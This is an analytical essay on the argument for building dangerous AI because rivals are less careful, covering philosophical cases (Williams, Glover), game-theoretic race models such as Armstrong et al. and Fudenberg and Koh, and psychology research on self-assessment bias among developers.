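# Building a dangerous technology because others are less careful: the belief in being the safest developer, and whether restraint lasts

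## The argument for building a dangerous technology because others are less careful

People who fear a technology sometimes build it because they expect that someone less careful will build it if they don't. Physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, continued to develop AI after their chief executives signed a statement on 30 May 2023 that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

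People who decide to build a dangerous technology for this reason usually rely on two ideas. The *safest-developer belief* is that the technology is less likely to end in disaster if one's own organisation or country builds it than if a rival does. The *replacement argument* is that refusing to build achieves nothing, or makes things worse, because someone else will build it instead. Someone can hold the belief and reject the argument, because even the most careful company in a field may do harm by joining if its arrival makes everyone else hurry.

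In AI, the dispute is mostly about *frontier developers*, companies that build AI models that are among the most capable. The feared disaster is often a failure of *alignment*, which means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. The reasoning is much the same for a bomb or a pathogen.

In the strongest version of the argument, a rival will build the technology whatever you do, there is a serious chance of catastrophe if the rival finishes first, and you would take more care. If you stay out, the danger remains and you lose any influence over how others build, what governments come to expect of builders, and what safety research anyone does on the newest systems. So if you care more about the outcome than about staying blameless, you should build.

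*Principles for the AGI Race*, which Saunders wrote after three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, breaks the reasoning into steps. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly most things a human can.) Alice is considering an action that is bad once she counts its effects on other people. She takes it anyway because it improves her chance of beating Bob, she thinks the world does better if she wins than if Bob does, and she judges that this benefit outweighs the harm. By Saunders's definition, Alice is racing even if she thinks her own speed has no effect on Bob's.

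### When entry lowers the risk

Let *r* be the chance of disaster if the less careful rival finishes first, and *h* the chance if you do. Let *q* be the *displacement*, the chance that your entry into the race makes you finish first instead of the rival. Let *t* be the amount the rival's risk falls because it copies your safety practices. Let *a* be the *acceleration risk*, the extra risk your entry creates by making everyone move faster.

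If you stay out, the risk is r. If you enter, then with probability q you finish first, at risk h. With probability 1 − q the rival still finishes first, at the reduced risk r − t. Either way you add a. The total is

qh + (1 − q)(r − t) + a

and subtracting this from r shows that entry lowers the total risk only if

**q(r − h) + (1 − q)t > a**

An illustrative case has r = 30%, h = 15%, q = 0.2 and t = 0. The 15% and 30% come from an online forum comment, whose writer offered them as what someone at Anthropic might believe about AGI built by Anthropic and by another company, respectively. Nobody has measured any of the five quantities.

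Even a rival twice as dangerous as you may not justify entering. Suppose the rival's risk is 30% and yours is 15%, and your entry has a probability q = 0.2 of changing who wins. Entering then reduces the expected risk by 0.2 × 15, or 3 percentage points. But any risk added by acceleration applies in full whoever wins, so each point of it cancels five points of the safety gap. If acceleration adds more than 3 points, it outweighs the benefit of entering.

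The result is also sensitive to an entrant overrating its own safety. If the true h is 25%, the gain falls to 1 point. If acceleration adds 2 points of risk, an entrant that believes h is 15% thinks it is cutting the total risk by 1 point when it is actually raising it by 1 point.

Entry can still be justified if rivals copy the entrant's safety practices. With h back at 15% and t = 2 points, the gain is 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 points. Even an entrant with no hope of finishing first (q = 0) could justify entering if t were larger than a. Something like this reasoning underlies the *race to the top*, Anthropic's name for its strategy of competing at the frontier so that rivals copy its safety practices. But t should include only the copying that entry caused, not practices rivals would have adopted anyway from a university or a regulator.

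The inequality also takes some things for granted, and a would-be builder ought to check them.

One assumption is that the rival will finish. If there is only an even chance that it does, staying out carries a risk of 15%, which is no worse than the entrant's own best case. Saunders warns builders against racing because they assume, without checking, that the contest is close. He adds that a competitor close behind may have got there by copying the leader, in which case it may not be able to overtake the leader or get far alone.

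The argument also assumes that finishing first will change what happens afterwards, for instance by stopping the rival or shaping the rules under which it builds. Otherwise, the more careful builder only adds a second source of danger. Suppose both builders eventually finish, and each has an independent chance of causing a disaster, 15% for the more careful builder and 30% for the rival. The combined risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 40.5%, whichever finishes first, compared with 30% if the rival had built alone.

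Saunders also wants a margin for error. He would not accept a benefit 1.1 times the cost as grounds for imposing a serious risk on other people, but he thinks ten times might do if independent reviewers checked the case for bias. In the example, a tenfold margin means an acceleration cost below 0.3 points. I doubt that anyone could estimate it to within 0.3 points, which seems to be a fair part of his reason for wanting the margin.

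### Not everyone can be the safest

When several rivals each believe they are the safest, at most one of them is right. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, illustrated the problem with an analogy in Time magazine in 2023. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway, and Bob can reason the same way about him.

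For example, three companies might each honestly put their own risk at 15% and everyone else's at 30%, when the true figure is 25% for all of them. Each expects to lower the overall risk by 3 points by displacing less careful developers and to raise it by 1 point by speeding up development, so entering makes sense by its own estimates. But since the companies are all equally safe, displacement brings no benefit, and together they raise the risk by 3 points.

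If developers' estimates of their own risk scatter around the truth, those who underestimate it most are the most likely to build the technology, so the belief in being the safest developer will be common among them whether or not it is true. Experiments on self-assessment give further reason to expect developers to err in their own favor. This evidence doesn't show that any particular company is wrong about itself. Saunders thinks some Western AI companies would be more responsible than others with a dangerous system, but he is unsure how large the difference is and expects it could change over time.

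### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart and Williams (1973) took opposite sides on whether an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong. Williams, who argued that they do not, invented the example of a chemist called George.

George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that refusing will not make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the post will certainly go to one of George's contemporaries, who has no scruples and would probably push the research along with more zeal. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

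George's case is the replacement argument under ideal conditions. Displacement is complete, because George gets the post instead of the zealot. Hiring him doesn't accelerate the work and may even slow it, because he will work more slowly. He also fills an existing post, whereas a company that enters a race adds a new competitor. Anyone who uses George's case to defend a new company therefore assumes that q is 1 and a is 0.

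Williams thought that a utilitarian would have to tell George to accept, and would find the answer obvious. He objected to both the answer and the reasoning behind it. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether I or someone else brings them about, and I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. Williams called this negative responsibility. It leaves out the thought that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". On the utilitarian view, George has to drop a conviction around which he may have built his life, merely because another man's ambitions mean that accepting would lead to a better outcome. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense that it cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from.

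He concluded that the utilitarian solution is wrong for George. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself. He supposed that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, though not for the utilitarian's reasons.

Jim's case is a weaker comparison than it looks, though a builder who fears extinction will say his position is closer to Jim's because so many lives depend on it. Jim knows what the soldiers will do if he refuses, and the captives are begging him to accept, whereas the builder is guessing at r, h and q, and most of the people whose lives are at stake have not been consulted. Williams conceded that such examples arbitrarily rule out alternatives, and that this complaint applies particularly to George's.

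### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in 1975 in a paper that takes this excuse as its title. The authorised Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), starts with a scientist who works on chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover first worries that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer or an overseer at a gas chamber, because someone will always take those jobs.

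But he did not think the excuse easy to refute, and he rejected the most familiar rebuttal, "what if everyone did that?" The full description of the act is working on chemical weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the post. If everyone in that position did so, the result would be the same as if one person did, so the test adds nothing. Versions of the test that ignore what others will do can lead to terrible decisions. A country in a balance of terror might conclude that it should disarm, and it might be destroyed if no other country did the same.

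Glover preferred to count all the consequences. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for useful work instead, while the person who replaces him was probably not choosing jobs by their usefulness. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Accepting has less obvious harms too. A scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can get away with commits himself to years of deception, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

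Glover used the term "spirals" for effects that reinforce themselves, such as a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying makes the next less willing to buy. Either a refusal to build the technology or a decision to enter the field could lead others to do the same, but it is very hard to predict where such a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. The effect of a refusal also depends on who refuses. Glover thought that someone like Bertrand Russell might change a great deal by standing apart, but that most people would not. By that reasoning, a leading company has much less right than a junior chemist to say that its choice makes no difference.

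Glover's treatment of small harms bears on the harm done by speeding up a race. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Instead of taking one villager's lunch, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate and claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits have taken all the lunches. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of the total, which he called the principle of divisibility. By this reasoning, if ten companies each speed up a race by an amount too small to detect, each is still responsible for a tenth of the acceleration. *Making No Difference* (2019), a Pomona College summary of a class on the paper, includes a student's objection that a share can be so small that counting it still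 does not show that anyone acted wrongly. That seems right for one driver's share of a city's smog, but it is less persuasive when the total is a percentage point of extinction risk and there are only a handful of contributors.

Glover admitted that side effects will not always favour refusal. If the scientist has a large family, no standing in his field and no prospect of other work, taking the job may be better on balance. Here Glover disagreed with Williams. In his view, someone who still refuses keeps their own hands clean while other people probably suffer for it, and he did not think that people lose their integrity by setting aside a strong moral feeling after examining it. He argued that we can admire the character of the person who refuses and still think the decision mistaken.

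For Glover, the inequality is the right kind of test as long as it includes every effect, such as the respectability that a careful entrant lends to the whole enterprise. But on Williams's view, the inequality could favour building and still not settle what George should do.

### The option that nobody builds

The inequality compares a world in which you enter with one in which you stay out and the rival builds. Grace objects that this leaves out a third possibility, an agreement under which nobody builds. She had argued earlier, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), that if you fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, you can try to build a safer one sooner, but you can also try to stop anyone from building such machines.

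In her article for Time, she argued that the arms-race analogy makes this option easy to overlook. In a classic arms race, one side can at least in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so even the side that rushes can lose by rushing. When everyone's separate incentives lead to disaster, it is best to get out of the situation if possible. People can talk to each other, make commitments, check that others keep them, and lobby governments for rules. She also pointed out that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care far more than the public does about which company wins, and that this is a reason not to let them decide whether there is a race.

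How much this omission matters depends on how likely agreement is. Suppose a serious attempt would succeed with probability p, and success would cut the risk from 30% to 5%, with the remaining risk allowing for cheating. The attempt would then reduce the expected risk by 25p percentage points. That is more than the 3 points from entry if p is above 12%, even before subtracting the risk that entry adds through acceleration. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but they show that seeking agreement can be the better bet even when it is unlikely to succeed.

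Defenders of entry reply that the chance of an agreement may be close to zero. Rivals distrust each other and cannot easily see what the others are building. They also disagree about the danger, and a company that thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to give up its profits. If agreement is impossible, the choice is between building the technology and leaving it to rivals. Defenders add that a company can negotiate while it builds, and that governments listen more to a company at the frontier than to critics outside it.

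Grace (2026) disputes the pessimism about coordination in *An easy coordination problem?*, asking what exactly the difficulty is supposed to be when four of the people apparently giving in to the pressure to race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, repeats that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer. If that is true, an agreement would need less policing than an arms treaty, because much of the work would be persuading each party that restraint is in its own interest. This is a big assumption, and it fails for any rival who thinks the technology is safe.

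Saunders argues more modestly that diplomacy is worth trying even if you expect it to fail, because it requires little compared with racing and not trying guarantees failure. Whether builders bargain better depends on whether their entry makes an agreement more or less likely. A frontier developer has expertise and can get a hearing, but it also has investors and is one more party that has to agree.

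A builder can hold back even without an agreement. *Unilateral restraint* is holding back without any promise that rivals will do the same. *Conditional restraint* is holding back only while rivals do, or only while the builder has a large enough lead. Saunders asks for something like this when he tells racers to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop, such as a lead big enough to make further speed unnecessary. *Pacing*, a term from the AI debate, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

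A company that drops out of the race gives up any benefits of displacement and copying, but it undoes the acceleration it caused only if rivals slow down in response. Game-theoretic models of races try to predict when rivals would slow down. If they keep their speed because they have already hired the people, learned the methods and raised the money, the company has lost its influence and the race is as fast as before.

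## What models of technology races predict

Whether one builder's restraint slows the others depends on what they would gain by continuing. Economists and philosophers have studied the choice between restraint and continuing with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They usually look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own. Every player may dislike an equilibrium and still be unable to escape it unless others change their choices too.

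### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

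A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and it values winning by se more than a rival's win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain no longer exceeds the added risk, at se/µ = 1/n. The safety level is then µ/(en) and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en.

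With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skimping on precautions then gives a team less of an advantage.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the second team is, and it gives up more safety the closer that team gets. In this model, the risk is always lowest when nobody knows any capabilities, but public capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own if enmity and µ are both low.

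Adding teams nearly always increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, meaning that capability matters much more to winning than taking safety risks does. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

These results weaken the case for entering a race in order to be the careful one. The entry inequality treats the entrant's own risk, h, as fixed, but in these models it depends on the race. Even a well-intentioned team that would choose complete safety if it were alone chooses less once it has rivals.

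### One mistaken builder is enough

The teams in that model are partly selfish, but unselfish actors can also build too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each launch a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. If the project is harmful, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five actors and p = 10%, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

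They recommend that actors make themselves harder to convince. An actor inclined to proceed should ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed if its estimate of that worth is above zero. Two actors should each require at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four should each require a full standard deviation. This gives Saunders's margin for error a firmer basis and implies that the margin should grow with the number of potential builders.

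Alternatively, the actors can vote and abide by the majority. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference in February 1975 could agree on guidelines.

The same arithmetic applies to agreements. If a treaty needs five signatures, and each party has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, a good treaty fails 41% of the time.

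I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, because it assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same study, they err together, and the chance stays at 10%. A shared bias in favour of building would instead raise the chance, to 67% if p were 20%.

A more important assumption for builders is that the project has the same value whoever undertakes it. A developer who believes it is the safest rejects this assumption, so it can accept that the curse exists and still claim to be an exception. But that claim is an estimate, so the curse applies to it too.

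*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* disputes the common idea that the unilateralist's curse affects every group of agents, and Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational actors could allow for it without communicating. The original paper also concedes that a rule against acting alone might not have improved history, since dissidents and mavericks have brought about much progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives this concession more weight. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. Neither reply is very reassuring when a single failure could be irreversible, but the dispute shows that the formula can't settle how much conformity is desirable.

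### When two firms can hold back

In both models everyone decides once, but real builders can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) set out to model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They asked when profit-seeking firms could pace themselves without government intervention, after several AI executives had called for pacing.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research raises the highest safe level of capability at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm passes this threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a firm that is behind adds nothing to it.

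A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Now start the firms level with each other, exactly on the threshold. If both pace at speed g, they face no hazard and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). Let d be the rate at which they discount future profits. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth

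1 / (d − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. The hazard may change as the firms pull away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an *effective hazard* λ, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Racing forever is then worth

1 / (d − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing. The discount rate cancels, leaving

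**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits from racing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, it equals 0.05. If time is measured in years, joint pacing becomes worthwhile once the effective hazard from racing reaches 5% a year.

A constant hazard of 4% a year means a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. These firms would still rather race, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the losses to society.

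The inequality determines which outcome both firms prefer, but they may not reach it. To work out which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, we need two cutoffs. The lower is (1 − g)(α − β), the same as in the payoff condition, and the upper is (1 − g)α. If g = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10.

Below 0.05, permanent pacing from the threshold cannot be an equilibrium. Either firm can break away and race, and whatever its rival does, it will do at least as well as it would if both raced.

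Between 0.05 and 0.10, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is also hurt less by its rival's, so its net loss depends on α − β. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing first, so it races even though the difference is only 1.5%.

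Above 0.10, the pacing strategy is still an equilibrium, but constant racing no longer is. A leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down, because the leader's own progress would create the hazard.

This limits the replacement argument. If two firms are equally advanced and one keeps racing, the other cannot lower the hazard by slowing down, because its rival will advance the technology anyway. But a firm with a lead can lower the hazard by slowing down, at least until the rival catches up.

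In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a leader may go slightly above the threshold before it waits. But pacing has to start before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. Past that point, both firms race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a blunter form of conditional restraint, in which each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. The threat to race forever can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth more than racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, above which the threat may not be credible. Faster safety research also helps. With a constant hazard above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 5% to 2%.

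### What rivals can see

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but AI companies often have internal models that they have not released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what a firm deploys. A firm that cheats can then race for a period L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can start racing too, but it cannot close the gap because the cheating firm is already moving at full speed.

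How long the lag can be before pacing stops being an equilibrium depends on the hazard above the threshold. With g = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 as before, a discount rate of 20% a year and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that any lag rules out pacing if the hazard is 5% a year. Pacing remains an equilibrium with a lag of up to about 1.4 years at 6%, 3.2 years at 7%, and any length at 10% or more. Joint racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

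*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a game where a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, both stop in time to limit the risk. If news of a stop travels too slowly, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. In the case studied, each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too. With enough mistrust, every equilibrium still ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact willing to stop. Building because of a belief about a rival can therefore lead to disaster even when the belief is false.

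Faster detection doesn't always help, though. At intermediate levels of trust, it can give each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

Transparency mostly helps here, whereas knowledge of rivals made things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model. I don't think the two findings conflict. In a race where everyone chooses once, a team can use knowledge of its rivals only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In a continuing race, it can also see that a rival has slowed down and slow down in response. The effect of transparency therefore depends on what outsiders reveal. Evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace supports restraint, while news that the rival is a month behind may tempt the leader to take less care.

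In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study the same problem when rivals differ in capability and have incomplete information about the differences. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the paper is about how that uncertainty affects investment in safety. The rivals' uncertainty is about capability, not about who is safer.

### Countries that might choose a moratorium

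Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply a one-shot model to two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every economically relevant field. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. The outcome also depends on the gap in capability between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the contest is, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

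For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, the model predicts a race if C, the harm of disaster relative to the benefit of winning, is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it doesn't. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Under this model, anyone who thinks human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good would expect a moratorium to be easy. Since no moratorium has followed, I infer that governments either put the risk well below 15% or do not weigh the loss as the model assumes.

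An uneven contest can produce what Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader then prefers to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard prefers to race even if the leader pauses. The leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. But it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%, even though the laggard races, because the careful state still wins two times in three.

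That result depends on a state being able to pause and still win, which is an odd feature of the model. "Pausing" here is closer to developing with complete safety than to stopping. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its evidence that states increasingly fear losing control is largely open letters, opinion polls, summit declarations and new safety institutes. These show concern but don't measure how much advantage a government would give up.

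### More rivals, and one rival holding back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys every company's stake.

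In the main scenario, three racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The companies race for two reasons: each counts only its own share of the damage its speed may cause, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving early. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk if it is done before the other cause is removed, and 65% when averaged over both orders of removing the two causes.

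These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose the assumed speed. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that speed the other motives don't explain. Someone who doubts the assumed speed has little reason to accept the percentages.

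The direction of the results is more useful. In Gan's model, each company races harder as the number of companies grows, if total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to a model where developers choose once. According to Gan, it shows that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Both results suggest that a new company does harm by speeding up the race, even if it is as careful as everyone else.

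When one company in Gan's model adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets some of the benefit of a common rule, but much less than all of it. Unilateral restraint looks less promising here than in Roussel's uneven contest, but more promising than in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two evenly matched firms, where a lone slowdown does not change the hazard.

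### A firm that is wrong about its own safety

The models explain little about a developer's belief that it is the safest. To explain that belief, they would have to include developers who differ in how safe they are and can misjudge it.

| Model | Can developers differ in safety? | Can a developer be wrong about its own safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, by choosing different precautions | No |
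| Bostrom and colleagues | No, a project has the same value whoever undertakes it | Only by misjudging the project as a whole |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | No, the hazard is the same whoever leads | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | No | No, though a firm may misjudge whether its rival will stop |
| Roussel and colleagues | Only by choosing to pause or race | No |
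| Gan | No, in the main scenario | No |

The short descriptions above of Emery-Xu's and Bueno de Mesquita's models cover differences in capability and in market structure, but not developers who misjudge their own safety.

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets us work out roughly what an overconfident firm would do, though this is my inference and Fudenberg and Koh do not claim it.

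With the earlier numbers and a true hazard of 8% a year, both firms do better by pacing, which is worth 6.67 per unit of current profit. But if one firm believes that its own safety work halves the hazard to 4% whenever it leads, and that breaking away first would keep it at least slightly ahead, it values racing at 7.14 and so it races. The threat that its rival will race in response doesn't deter it, because it thinks it would do well in such a race.

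The second firm knows the true hazard and would rather pace. But once the first firm is racing, slowing down would reduce the second firm's profits without making anyone safer, so it races too. One overconfident firm is therefore enough to make both race. The true payoff from racing is 5.56, which leaves both firms about 17% worse off than if they had paced.

More generally, the firm breaks away if the hazard it perceives is below (1 − g)(α − β), here 5%. If the true hazard is 8%, the firm has to underestimate it by more than three eighths to break away, and if it is 20%, by more than three quarters. Pacing is therefore most fragile when the true hazard is only moderately above the cutoff.

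Underrating a rival's safety has a different effect. Suppose a firm correctly judges its own hazard to be 8% but believes its rival's would be 16%. As long as it trusts the rival to pace, it has no reason to break away, because both hazards are above the 5% threshold. If it expects the rival to race, however, the belief gives it an extra reason to get ahead and stay there. Overrating one's own safety can therefore break a working pacing arrangement, while underrating a rival's makes it harder to leave a race that has already begun.

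Showing rivals each other's progress would not solve the first problem, because the overconfident firm would race even when everyone's progress was visible. It would need a better estimate of the hazard it poses, from someone who doesn't benefit from a low estimate.

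## Experiments on self-assessment, excuses and racing

One overconfident firm is enough to break a pacing arrangement, so it matters how common such overconfidence is. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to compare themselves with an average peer. A typical person who claims to be above average is probably mistaken, but could be right if a few very low scorers drag the average down.

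### Rating oneself above average

The better-than-average effect is the tendency to rate oneself above one's average peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples from 124 articles, with more than 950,000 participants. The average effect size was 0.78, which is the mean advantage people gave themselves over the average person, divided by the standard deviation of that advantage. If those advantages follow a bell curve, about 78% of people placed themselves above average. When Zell and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that journals had left out unfavourable results, the effect size fell to 0.50 under their harshest assumption.

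People's tendency to rate themselves above average was stronger for personality traits (an effect size of 0.89) than for abilities (0.51), and the harshest assumption about missing studies reduced the figure for abilities to 0.09. In seven samples that compared easy abilities with hard ones, people rated themselves well above average at the easy ones (1.10) and below average at the hard ones (−0.52).

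The belief in being the safest developer combines a claim about motives with a claim about skill. The experiments give more reason to doubt a company's claim that it cares more about safety than its rivals do than its claim that it is better at aligning AI systems. People flatter themselves most about their character, but they tend to underrate themselves on very hard skills such as alignment.

A flattering self-assessment can still be informative. If every company understated its own risk by the same amount, the one that rated itself safest would still be the safest. Zell and colleagues cite an earlier synthesis of 22 meta-analyses that found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated ability and measured performance. At that correlation, people who rate themselves two standard deviations above average would, on average, perform only about 0.6 standard deviations above average.

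Most of a group can also be better than its average. If one company in five is reckless and the other four are equally careful, all four are right to think they are safer than average. But at most half of a group can be above the median, so some studies avoid the problem by asking people what percentage of their peers they outrank. The effect was smaller in those studies, at 0.62, and fell to 0.21 under the harshest assumption. In any case, the entry inequality compares an entrant with the rival it would displace, not with the average.

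### Feeling more moral than other people

People seem to overrate their morality more than their other qualities. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) analysed the answers of 270 participants recruited online. Each participant rated how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person, and how desirable each trait was. On a scale from 1 to 7, the mean rating for being trustworthy was 6.10 for themselves and 4.30 for the average person.

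Some of that gap is reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so a cautious judge will rate strangers nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay tried to remove the effect of this caution. They first found that, for moral traits, self-ratings rose by 0.76 points for each extra point of a trait's desirability, while ratings of the average person rose by 0.21. They then measured how closely a typical participant's self-ratings tracked the group's average self-ratings, and got 0.85.

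The researchers used these numbers to work out how participants should have rated themselves, given how they rated others. The slope should have been 0.21/0.85, or 0.25, but it was 0.76, about three times as steep. By this test, 90% of participants rated their own morality too highly without good reason, compared with 81% for traits such as competence and determination. For sociability, the same calculation gives 0.30/0.52, or 0.58, and the actual slope was 0.56, so caution about strangers explained the whole gap between participants' ratings of themselves and others.

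The test assumes that people's good opinions of their own character are about equally well founded, and Tappin and McKay had no record of how anyone behaved. They also offer a more charitable explanation, that thinking poorly of strangers may be prudent because trusting a dishonest one can do more harm than distrusting an honest one. A developer could defend a low opinion of its rivals as the same kind of precaution. But it could not then use that opinion as its estimate of r, the rival's risk, in the entry inequality, because exaggerating r makes entry look better than it is.

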